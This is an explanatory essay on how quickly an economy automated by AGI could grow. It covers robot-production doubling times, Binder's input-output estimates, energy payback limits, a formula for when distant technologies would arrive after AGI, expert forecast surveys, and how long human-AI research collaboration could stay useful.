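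The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high because it compares average firms with the very best, which may also have better equipment or a better location. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series, Binder uses data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only a third of that gap to things AGI could fix, such as poor management. Closing that third would raise output by about 17%, and this smaller gain would reduce the tenfold estimate to about fivefold. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require more machines, although some of the new workers could use the many factories that now stand idle at night.

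At this stage, people would still contribute something AI lacked, but AI would give the instructions. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the extra productivity might require workers to give up some of their freedom.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value had been new buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
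- A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, at twice the usual pace, could do the work of six labourers who earn $40,000 a year each. It would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would take longer, so Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to about a year.

Both estimates assume that owners reinvest everything. In the comments on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its two writers conceded that if people kept consuming 80% of output, each doubling would take five times as long.

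Each doubling would take less time than the last if robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and every three doublings halve the cost, which doubles the growth rate. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in a little over four years, instead of nine years at a constant rate. The next doubling would take six to seven weeks. This assumes that mines, power stations and everything else robots depend on improve just as quickly.

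The last stage is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build things from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be faster because small things can copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar guess that such machines might double in days or weeks. Unlike these organisms, though, the machines would also have to be able to make everything else in a modern economy. Nobody has built machines like this, and the estimate is much more speculative than the one for robot factories.

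### Why it would start later than an explosion in software

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over cognitive work before physical work. AI systems can learn how people do office jobs from documents and screen recordings, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than physical production, and it can run entirely on computers.

They also expect physical growth to be slower once it starts. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to double. The delays within the loop are also longer, because making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

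Robots and factories that build more of themselves would eventually help improve AI too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build and run chip factories, the chips are used to train better AI systems, and those systems design better robots.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases his estimate on records of what industries buy from one another. He assumes that AGI can do all the work but that no other technology improves. The calculation has four steps:

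1. US government tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries bought from the others, such as the electricity and ore that went into a dollar's worth of aluminium.
2. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder also accounts for how quickly they wear out.
3. Binder replaces human labour with robots and computing, which each industry then has to buy like any other input.
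4. Using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, he finds the mix of industries that grows fastest if all output is reinvested.

An economy that makes only machines illustrates the last step. Suppose 100 machines produce 100 new ones a year. Making them uses up parts and materials worth 40 machines, and 10 old machines wear out. That leaves 50 for expansion, so the economy grows 50% a year. Von Neumann's method applies the same calculation to every product at once to find the highest growth rate that all the industries can sustain together.

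In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which covers 398 industries, Binder finds that the American economy could double its physical output roughly every year, but only by making very different things. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Consumer goods and most services would almost disappear, so the result doesn't depend on whether robots can replace waiters or babysitters.

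The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Each row includes those above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
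| New equipment waits a month and new buildings six months before use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's essay gives similar doubling times for three separate changes in assumptions. Output doubles every 20 months if people consume half of it, and in well under two years with construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time is closer to two years than one.

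These changes seem small individually, but they add up. With plants running day and night, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years, before accounting for delays or consumption. If consumption slowed growth in the same proportion as in the table, doubling would take nearly three years. Binder also assumes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees is not enough. Growth would still be much faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

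A robot could cost little compared with the labour it replaces. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. It would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 in early 2025 and suggested that each doubling of production might cut costs by 20%. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would lower the cost to about $11,000.

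Robots at these prices cannot yet replace a worker, and those that can may cost more. In Binder's technical results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 with today's working hours, although he writes in his essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly.

Keeping production methods fixed makes the estimate of growth too low in some ways. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for nearly all its life. Older methods might become useful again. A steel mill of 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be an advantage if labour were almost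 free. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Assuming fixed production methods also leaves out some costs. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold, and miners would have to turn to poorer ores. Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose machines can produce their own value in new machines each year, but new ones take six months to enter service. The economy then doubles in about 12 months. If the machines become twice as productive, the doubling time falls only to about 7 months, because the six-month wait stays the same.

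### Energy payback time

Energy also limits how fast capacity can grow. A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar farm pays back its energy in a year and all its power goes into building more solar farms, capacity can grow at a continuous rate of at most 100% a year, doubling in about eight months. If half the power goes to other uses, doubling takes at least about 17 months. However cheap labour becomes, exceeding this limit requires a power source that takes less energy to build.

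This explains why giving up fossil fuels would slow Binder's economy. He puts the payback time of solar power at about 1.6 years in an electrified version of the American economy, so solar capacity would take at least 13 months to double. For oil, gas and the electricity they now help to generate, the payback time is about a month.

Better designs could greatly raise the limit. Binder designed a solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour, using thin plastic panels that last one year instead of 25. He calculates that it could generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, even with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Counting the factories that make the parts, the system could double in about two weeks.

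This limit applies to the energy system, and robots and chips might take much longer to multiply. The design also depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that has been shown to last hundreds of hours, not a year. In *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, Epoch AI calls for more engineering studies that assume abundant AI labour and names Binder's as the only public example it knows of, so there are few other estimates to compare it with.

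### Why the first doubling would be slow

A robot economy would start from almost nothing. Suppose it begins at 1% of the size of today's economy and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It would take more than six and a half years to match today's economy, which would double total output. Total output would then double again in only about 19 months.

Investment from the rest of the economy would shorten the wait. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. It grows slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of expensive equipment. During those first years, AI companies could expand their data centres faster than the grid grows by outbidding other users for power, but laboratories and factories would be competing for the same machinery and builders.

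In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, twice the annualized rate of six months earlier, though mostly for research and marketing. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Current supplies would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

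Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working around the clock could replace about 40 million full-time workers, a small share of the billions of people who do physical work. The estimate leaves out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would speed up growth more in later years than in the first few.

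### What could hold it back

Chip production may be harder to expand than steel or robot production. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* cites a forecast that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow 14% a year, and argues that AGI with humanoid robots might raise that growth rate by only 20–30% within two or three years. Chipmakers have to run test wafers through thousands of steps to find out why some chips fail, and only one company makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he has not investigated this bottleneck in detail. A shortage would affect research more than total output, because the AIs doing the research run on chips.

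Robots must also be able to do the work. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that about a third of the labour in an automated economy's core industries needs movement and skilled hands, and that more than half needs no body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that human dexterity depends on about 17,000 touch sensors in the hand, which current robots do not try to reproduce. Binder answers that people with simple two-fingered hooks in place of hands can farm and weld, and that a machine can have its tools attached directly.

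He guesses that today's machines would still fail at a few percent of tasks, such as threading loose cables or working by feel inside a cabinet. If people had to do only one task in twenty and everyone moved to those tasks, output could still grow 20-fold before it required more workers.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation among nine objections to explosive growth. In Binder's model, slow permits alone would have a limited effect. If new buildings stood unused for two years, the doubling time with plants running day and night would rise from about 10 months to 17. An outright ban would be a much bigger obstacle, and voters might want one if robot factories took over land or jobs.

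Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because a country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer, better armed and less dependent on its citizens' labour than one that banned them. This assumes that such a country can get what it needs, which a few governments could make difficult while advanced chips depend on one company's machines.

Owners also need a reason to keep expanding. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would need new wants, military rivalry or owners who valued expansion for its own sake.

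Moorhouse interviewed Binder about these estimates in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a discussion forum, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's own claim is conditional on full automation. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

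## Forecasting when a particular technology would arrive

A forecast that some technology is 60 or 100 years away usually assumes that research carries on at about its present pace. If AGI arrives partway through the wait, that assumption fails. Suppose a technology needs N years of progress at today's pace, AGI arrives in year T, and the field then moves k times faster, where k is its speed-up factor. Research covers T years' worth of the work before AGI. The rest takes (N − T) ÷ k years, so the technology arrives in year

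T + (N − T) ÷ k

Suppose AGI arrives in 10 years (T = 10) and then makes progress 10 times faster (k = 10). A technology that would be 60 years away without AGI has 50 years of work left when AGI arrives. That work takes five years, so the technology arrives in year 15. A technology that would be 100 years away has 90 years of work left and arrives in year 19. Two forecasters who gave these estimates for the same technology would therefore disagree by four years instead of 40.

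The table repeats the calculation with a smaller speed-up, and with ten years of the remaining work as serial time that AI cannot shorten.

| After AGI arrives in year 10 | N = 60 | N = 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | Year 60 | Year 100 | 40 years |
| k = 3 | Year 27 | Year 40 | 13 years |
| k = 3, with a fixed ten-year delay | Year 33 | Year 47 | 13 years |
| k = 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | 4 years |
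| k = 10, with a fixed ten-year delay | Year 24 | Year 28 | 4 years |

When the speed-up factor k is 10, making a technology one year harder delays it by about five weeks, while a year's delay to AGI delays it by almost eleven months. Whenever k is above 2, an extra year before AGI delays the technology more than an extra year of difficulty does. The arrival date also depends heavily on k. Lowering k from 10 to 3 delays the harder technology by 21 years.

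Some writers already reason this way. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a forum post, argues that anyone who thought space development plausible this century should now think it plausible within two decades. *The future will be weirder than that* supposes that another 500 years of research would produce self-replicating space probes and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with molecular precision. It estimates that with a hundredfold speed-up, these technologies would arrive in about five years.

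### When the shortcut fails

AGI would not affect the arrival date of a technology that arrives before it. For later technologies, difficulty looks unimportant in the formula only if the estimates of N differ by decades. With T and k both at 10, a technology could arrive in year 59 or year 509 if nobody knows whether it needs 500 years or 5,000, and it would never arrive if physics rules it out.

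Fields differ in how much experiment and waiting they need, so both k and the fixed delays differ between technologies. These differences can reverse the order in which technologies arrive. If only the 60-year technology has the ten-year delay, it arrives in year 24, five years after the supposedly harder one.

The speed-up factor could also change over time. If research was still at today's pace when AGI arrived and then doubled in speed every year, the two technologies would arrive less than a year apart, around year 16. If AI speeds up research before it counts as AGI, everything would come sooner than the formula implies.

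The meaning of N is also unclear for a technology that hardly anyone works on. Interstellar travel might be 500 years away partly because few people are paid to study it. AGI could multiply the effort there far more than in a crowded field such as cancer research, so a neglected technology could have both a large N and a large k.

History gives some reason to doubt that technologies will arrive very suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a technological jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Single advances worth more than about ten years seem to be rare, and the researchers had verified only around five. They excluded cases where a measure first rises from zero, such as when someone builds the first example of a machine. The finding is evidence against one invention delivering a century of progress at once. It is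 weaker evidence against a tenfold speed-up, which could come from many ordinary advances in quick succession.

### Estimating how hard a technology is

In July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that people who discuss life after AGI have thought a lot about how good the AIs might be, but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. They find it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts, but they are less sure that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to building nanotechnology.

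Economic growth is a poor substitute for such estimates. Even if AGI raised world GDP a hundredfold, we could not tell from that figure whether people could travel to other stars. Denain and Ho also give little weight to comparisons with organisms whose populations double in days, such as the fruit flies that Davidson and Hadshar mention. The flies prove that physical things can double quickly, but not that AI could build machines that do.

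They propose a procedure with three steps:

1. **Define the technology concretely.** Their example is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. **Fix the assumptions about AI.** One might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip. One also has to say how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
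3. **Estimate how long these AIs would take, or what resources they would need.** Changing the assumptions then shows which ones matter. AIs that think a hundred times faster than people might finish much sooner, or hardly sooner at all.

Besides filling in N, the third step can assign separate times to design, testing and factory construction, whereas the formula applies one speed-up factor to everything.

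Denain and Ho answer three objections, one of which is that people have already done this work. Engineers have described routes to nanotechnology and other distant technologies, but hardly anyone except Binder has stated what AI could contribute.

Denain and Ho cite two successes in reply to another objection, that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11 kilometres a second. Ignoring gravity and air resistance on the way up, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second must start at about 16 times its final mass to reach that speed, and one with an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second must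 start at about 60,000 times. Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would be good enough and gunpowder would not. In the second case, Arthur C. Clarke worked out about 19 years early that three satellites at fixed points above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere.

Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples, and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. They add that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will exist. They are right about this, but it weakens the examples as support for their third step. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that space travel was possible but not that it was 41 years away, and a forecast for the years after AGI needs a duration.

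The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho suggest modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the weaker AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed, though forecasters would at least have learned what the smarter ones would have to do better.

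### Starships and nanotechnology within two years

A claim by Ajeya Cotra, who led grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy in 2024, prompted the essay. Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would invent technologies radically faster than people could, and would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process".

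If such a technology were otherwise 100 years away when the process began, finishing it in two years would require an average speed-up of 50, or 250 if it were 500 years away. Even a speed-up of 50 is about five times what Amodei expects in biology.

A high average speed-up would not be enough if the work contained a long chain of steps that depend on one another. Eight consecutive three-month rounds of testing would fill the two years and leave no time to build anything. Anyone defending the claim would have to list the experiments, instruments and factories that the technology requires and show that the longest such chain would take less than two years. For nanotechnology, that means knowing how many generations of tools separate today's laboratories from a machine that can place molecules where its designers want them.

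In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says she thinks AIs that beat the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely will probably appear in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two later, they could control enough robots to do all the work of making more AIs, including mining the raw materials and running the chip factories, though she is quite uncertain how hard this would be. If the two years began when the expert-beating AIs appeared, building the robots might take most of that time, and the AIs would have to develop the spacecraft alongside them.

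The word "spacecraft" also needs a definition, because a laboratory might launch a one-gram craft at half the speed of light long before anyone could launch a 35-tonne craft at that speed. The one-gram craft would have about as much kinetic energy as a large power station generates in four hours. The 35-tonne craft would have 35 million times as much, which is most of the energy the world uses in a year.

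### A worked example: probes that copy themselves

The 35-tonne craft comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), one of the most detailed studies of this kind. Armstrong and Sandberg use what they call exploratory engineering, which means working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be within people's reach in future. They warn that checking compatibility with physics is much easier than judging what people could plausibly achieve. The study assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task that can be performed at all.

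The cargo is a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a solar-powered factory for more acorns. The replicator has to slow down at its destination, so it travels with a rocket and fuel. With nuclear fission, a probe that can stop from half the speed of light weighs 35 tonnes. With fusion, a probe that can stop from 80% of the speed of light weighs 15 tonnes. With antimatter, a 5-kilogram probe could stop from 99% of the speed of light, but it would need far more antimatter than anyone can make.

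The launches get their energy from a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun. Machines would build it by taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. A tenth of the energy lifts material into space, half of that material becomes collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Because the new collectors supply energy to lift more material, the process speeds up and dismantles the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass going in the last four. Six hours of the sun's output would then be enough to send two fusion probes to each of 760 million galaxies.

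This result depends strongly on the replicator's weight. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself. With replicators that heavy, the same launches would take 11,400 years of the sun's output. The difference hardly mattered to them because they were asking why no aliens have reached Earth, and 11,400 years is short compared with the age of the galaxy. It does matter when forecasting what AGI could build in a decade.

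The 31 years are counted from when automated mines and factories are already working on Mercury, so they also don't forecast when people could have a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that AI and self-replicating machines will be available at some point in the next few millennia. In a discussion under *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, one commenter likens the gap between today's papers on space mining and a self-replicating factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. AGI might greatly shorten the time needed to develop such a factory. Because extra thinking does not make a slow factory run faster, AGI would shorten the 31 years mainly by starting with more panels or by cutting the five-year processing step.

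### How far forecasters disagree about the date and the speed

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey on when AGI might arrive. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

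The table applies the formula to the experts' dates, counting from 2026 with a k of 10.

| AGI arrives in | 60 years away at today's pace | 100 years away at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 2044 | 2048 |
| 2050 | 2054 | 2058 |
| 2065 | 2067 | 2071 |
| Never | 2086 | 2126 |

Each technology arrives 23 years later if AGI comes at the late date instead of the early one, while the difference in difficulty adds only four years.

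The panel's dates may be too late, because AI has been advancing faster than the panel forecast. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

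The panel's definition is also stricter than the formula requires. The formula depends on when AI can do most of the research in a technology's field, which could be years before AI outperforms nearly all lawyers and accountants.

The public and people who build AI have very different expectations about research. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). When the pollster asked a new sample of adults in September, 44% expected this.

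Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, but they also work for a company that gains if the optimists are right. Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Neither answer is an estimate of k, because one Nobel-level discovery would not show how often AI could make another, and a task that takes a quarter of the time may be a small part of a project.

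People disagree even more about the size of the speed-up. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin says informed people's estimates of AGI's peak effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. Cotra thinks the two sides are looking at different periods of history. Those who expect a small effect point to 150 years of roughly 2% annual growth in the richest economies, a rate that electricity and computers sustained but did not raise. Those who expect a large effect look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year or less.

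Wiblin's range is for growth, but if technology sped up in the same proportion, k would be about 1.15 on the low estimate and about 500 on the high one. If AGI arrived in ten years, a technology that would otherwise be 100 years away would arrive in year 88 on the low estimate, and about two months after AGI on the high one.

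## What collaboration between people and AGI means, and how long it could last

People might do a large part of the research or none of it, however much AGI speeds it up. "Collaboration" can refer to at least four arrangements, and in some of them people may add nothing that AGI alone would not supply. One way to check whether people add anything is to ask what would change if they left.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens if the people leave |
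|---|---|---|
| People use AI as a tool | A chemist has an AI model summarise papers | The work stops |
| Each side supplies what the other lacks | A doctor examines a patient and an AI model reads the scans | The results get worse |
| People set goals and check results | Managers choose a research question and approve the answer | The work continues, but perhaps towards the wrong goal or with more mistakes |
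| People are physically joined to AI | A researcher has a brain implant | It depends on how much the person's own thinking adds |

The first arrangement lasts only while AI cannot do the rest of the chemist's job, which includes choosing the question, planning the experiments and interpreting the results. AGI could do all of that. A physical connection to AI would not guarantee that a person contributes anything. If the researcher with the implant only carried out the AI's suggestions, a robot could replace the researcher without any loss.

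Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates how far AI has taken over each task in AI research, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task and a person reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large pieces while the person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. As the level rises, people do less of the work, and their contribution shifts toward directing it.

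### Joint periods

In 2023, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed that a field can pass through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may help a little. In the joint period, people and AI have different strengths, and together they outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing or make the results worse. They say some fields may never reach the AI period and others may skip the joint period.

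Chess has passed through all three stages. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

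The 2005 tournament took place eight years after a computer beat the world champion, so AI can overtake the best people in a field while their help is still useful. Replacement also need not end paid work. Chess professionals still earn money from tournaments because audiences want to watch people play.

### Whether teams beat AI alone

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either could alone. Evidence of augmentation shows that AI helps people, but only evidence of synergy shows that the results would get worse if the people left.

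*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. They beat both partners in only 30% of cases, according to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026).

When people outperformed AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when AI outperformed people, adding people tended to make the results worse. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73% and the team 69%. The AI helped the people a great deal, but they were poor at judging when to overrule it.

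Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall effect in either direction when they considered only the studies from 2022 and 2023. So it was still unclear whether newer systems would make better partners.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since examined experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of people without it. But teams did worse than the better partner working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier analysis.

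The second comparison is weaker because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of AI alone. Without the outliers, the gap shrinks to 0.20. The comparison also doesn't directly measure what people add to AI, because the better partner was sometimes the person. When the two partners are about equally good, the higher score may be due to chance, which would make the team look worse than it is.

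Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments may explain this, but dividing the work is a plausible way to keep people from overruling AI when they shouldn't. It helps only as long as people do their parts better than AI would.

### How different mistakes help, and for how long

Even when AI is stronger overall, people can improve the results if they make different mistakes from the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people with AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. The benefit would be smaller if both relied on the same literature and made the same mistakes.

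This benefit could disappear as AI improves. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and an AI casts the deciding vote when they disagree. If all three make mistakes independently, the doctors are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and disagree in 32%. The group's accuracy is therefore 64% plus 32% times the AI's accuracy.

| AI alone | Doctors alone | Group |
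|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 94% | 80% | 94% |
| 99% | 80% | 96% |

The joint period lasts while the AI's accuracy is between 50% and about 94%, so its error rate halves about three times, from 50% to 6%. The joint period would last about three years if the error rate halved every year, or about a year and a half if it halved every six months. Faster progress in AI would therefore shorten the joint period, unless people also improved.

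Once the AI is more than 94% accurate, it does better by ignoring the two doctors' votes. But the doctors' help could remain useful for longer if they knew something the AI did not, such as how a patient had behaved during an examination.

### Where research stands now

AI research is a good example of a joint period. Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, where "led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

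The estimate relies on Claude's assessment of its own role. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Records may also leave out decisions people make in conversation, which would understate the human contribution.

Outside evidence also suggests that AI is helping. Researchers examined company data and interviewed staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence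 that METR found most informative.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A doubling therefore suggests that Claude also speeds up work that people still lead, but it doesn't show how well Claude would do alone.

Choosing which problems to solve may be the job people keep longest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees progress from carrying out specified tasks, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth solving. Claude is already getting better at an intermediate skill, deciding what to do next within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose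 from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Researchers may make more mistakes than usual at such points, so the test doesn't show that Claude could direct a whole project better.

AI agents have completed a large mathematics project with very little human direction. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

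But the project depended on people in other ways. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and colleagues had designed. It maps how the theorems depend on one another, so agents can choose what to prove next. The agents also followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, stresses that the result is not new mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

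Most of the human contribution came before the successful run began. The agents might still have finished if Peng had left during those 11 days, but they might have failed again without Prove2Me, and they would have faced a much harder problem without Wiles's proof. That earlier kind of contribution could shrink too, because AGI could design its own platforms and find new proofs, as Claude helped to do for the Riemann hypothesis.

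### Comparative advantage

Even if AGI were better than people at everything, people might still have useful work to do, because who should do a task depends on what each side would give up to do it. This argument comes from the economist David Ricardo, who used it to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently.

Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or check 20 in a day, while a person can write one or check four. If the person spends the day checking four reports, that saves the AI a fifth of a day, which is enough time to write two more. If the person writes instead, that adds only one report. The person should therefore check reports, even though the AI checks them five times as fast.

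We can infer little from this argument about how well the person would live. A day of the person's work is worth at most the two extra reports. If AI became ten times as fast at both tasks, the person's help would still be worth two reports, but reports would be much cheaper. The person's pay might then buy plenty of things that AI makes cheaply, but less food or housing if land remained scarce.

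The argument also leaves out the time an AI would spend working with people. In the example, the AI runs around the clock and the person saves it 4.8 hours a day. If explaining the work and correcting mistakes takes the AI five hours a day, it would do better alone. Once the AI is ten times as fast, the person saves it only 29 minutes a day. Unless the time AI spends on people falls as quickly as the time they save it, comparative advantage is no longer a reason to include them.

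### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why comparative advantage would not reserve essential work for people. His model assumes that AGI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

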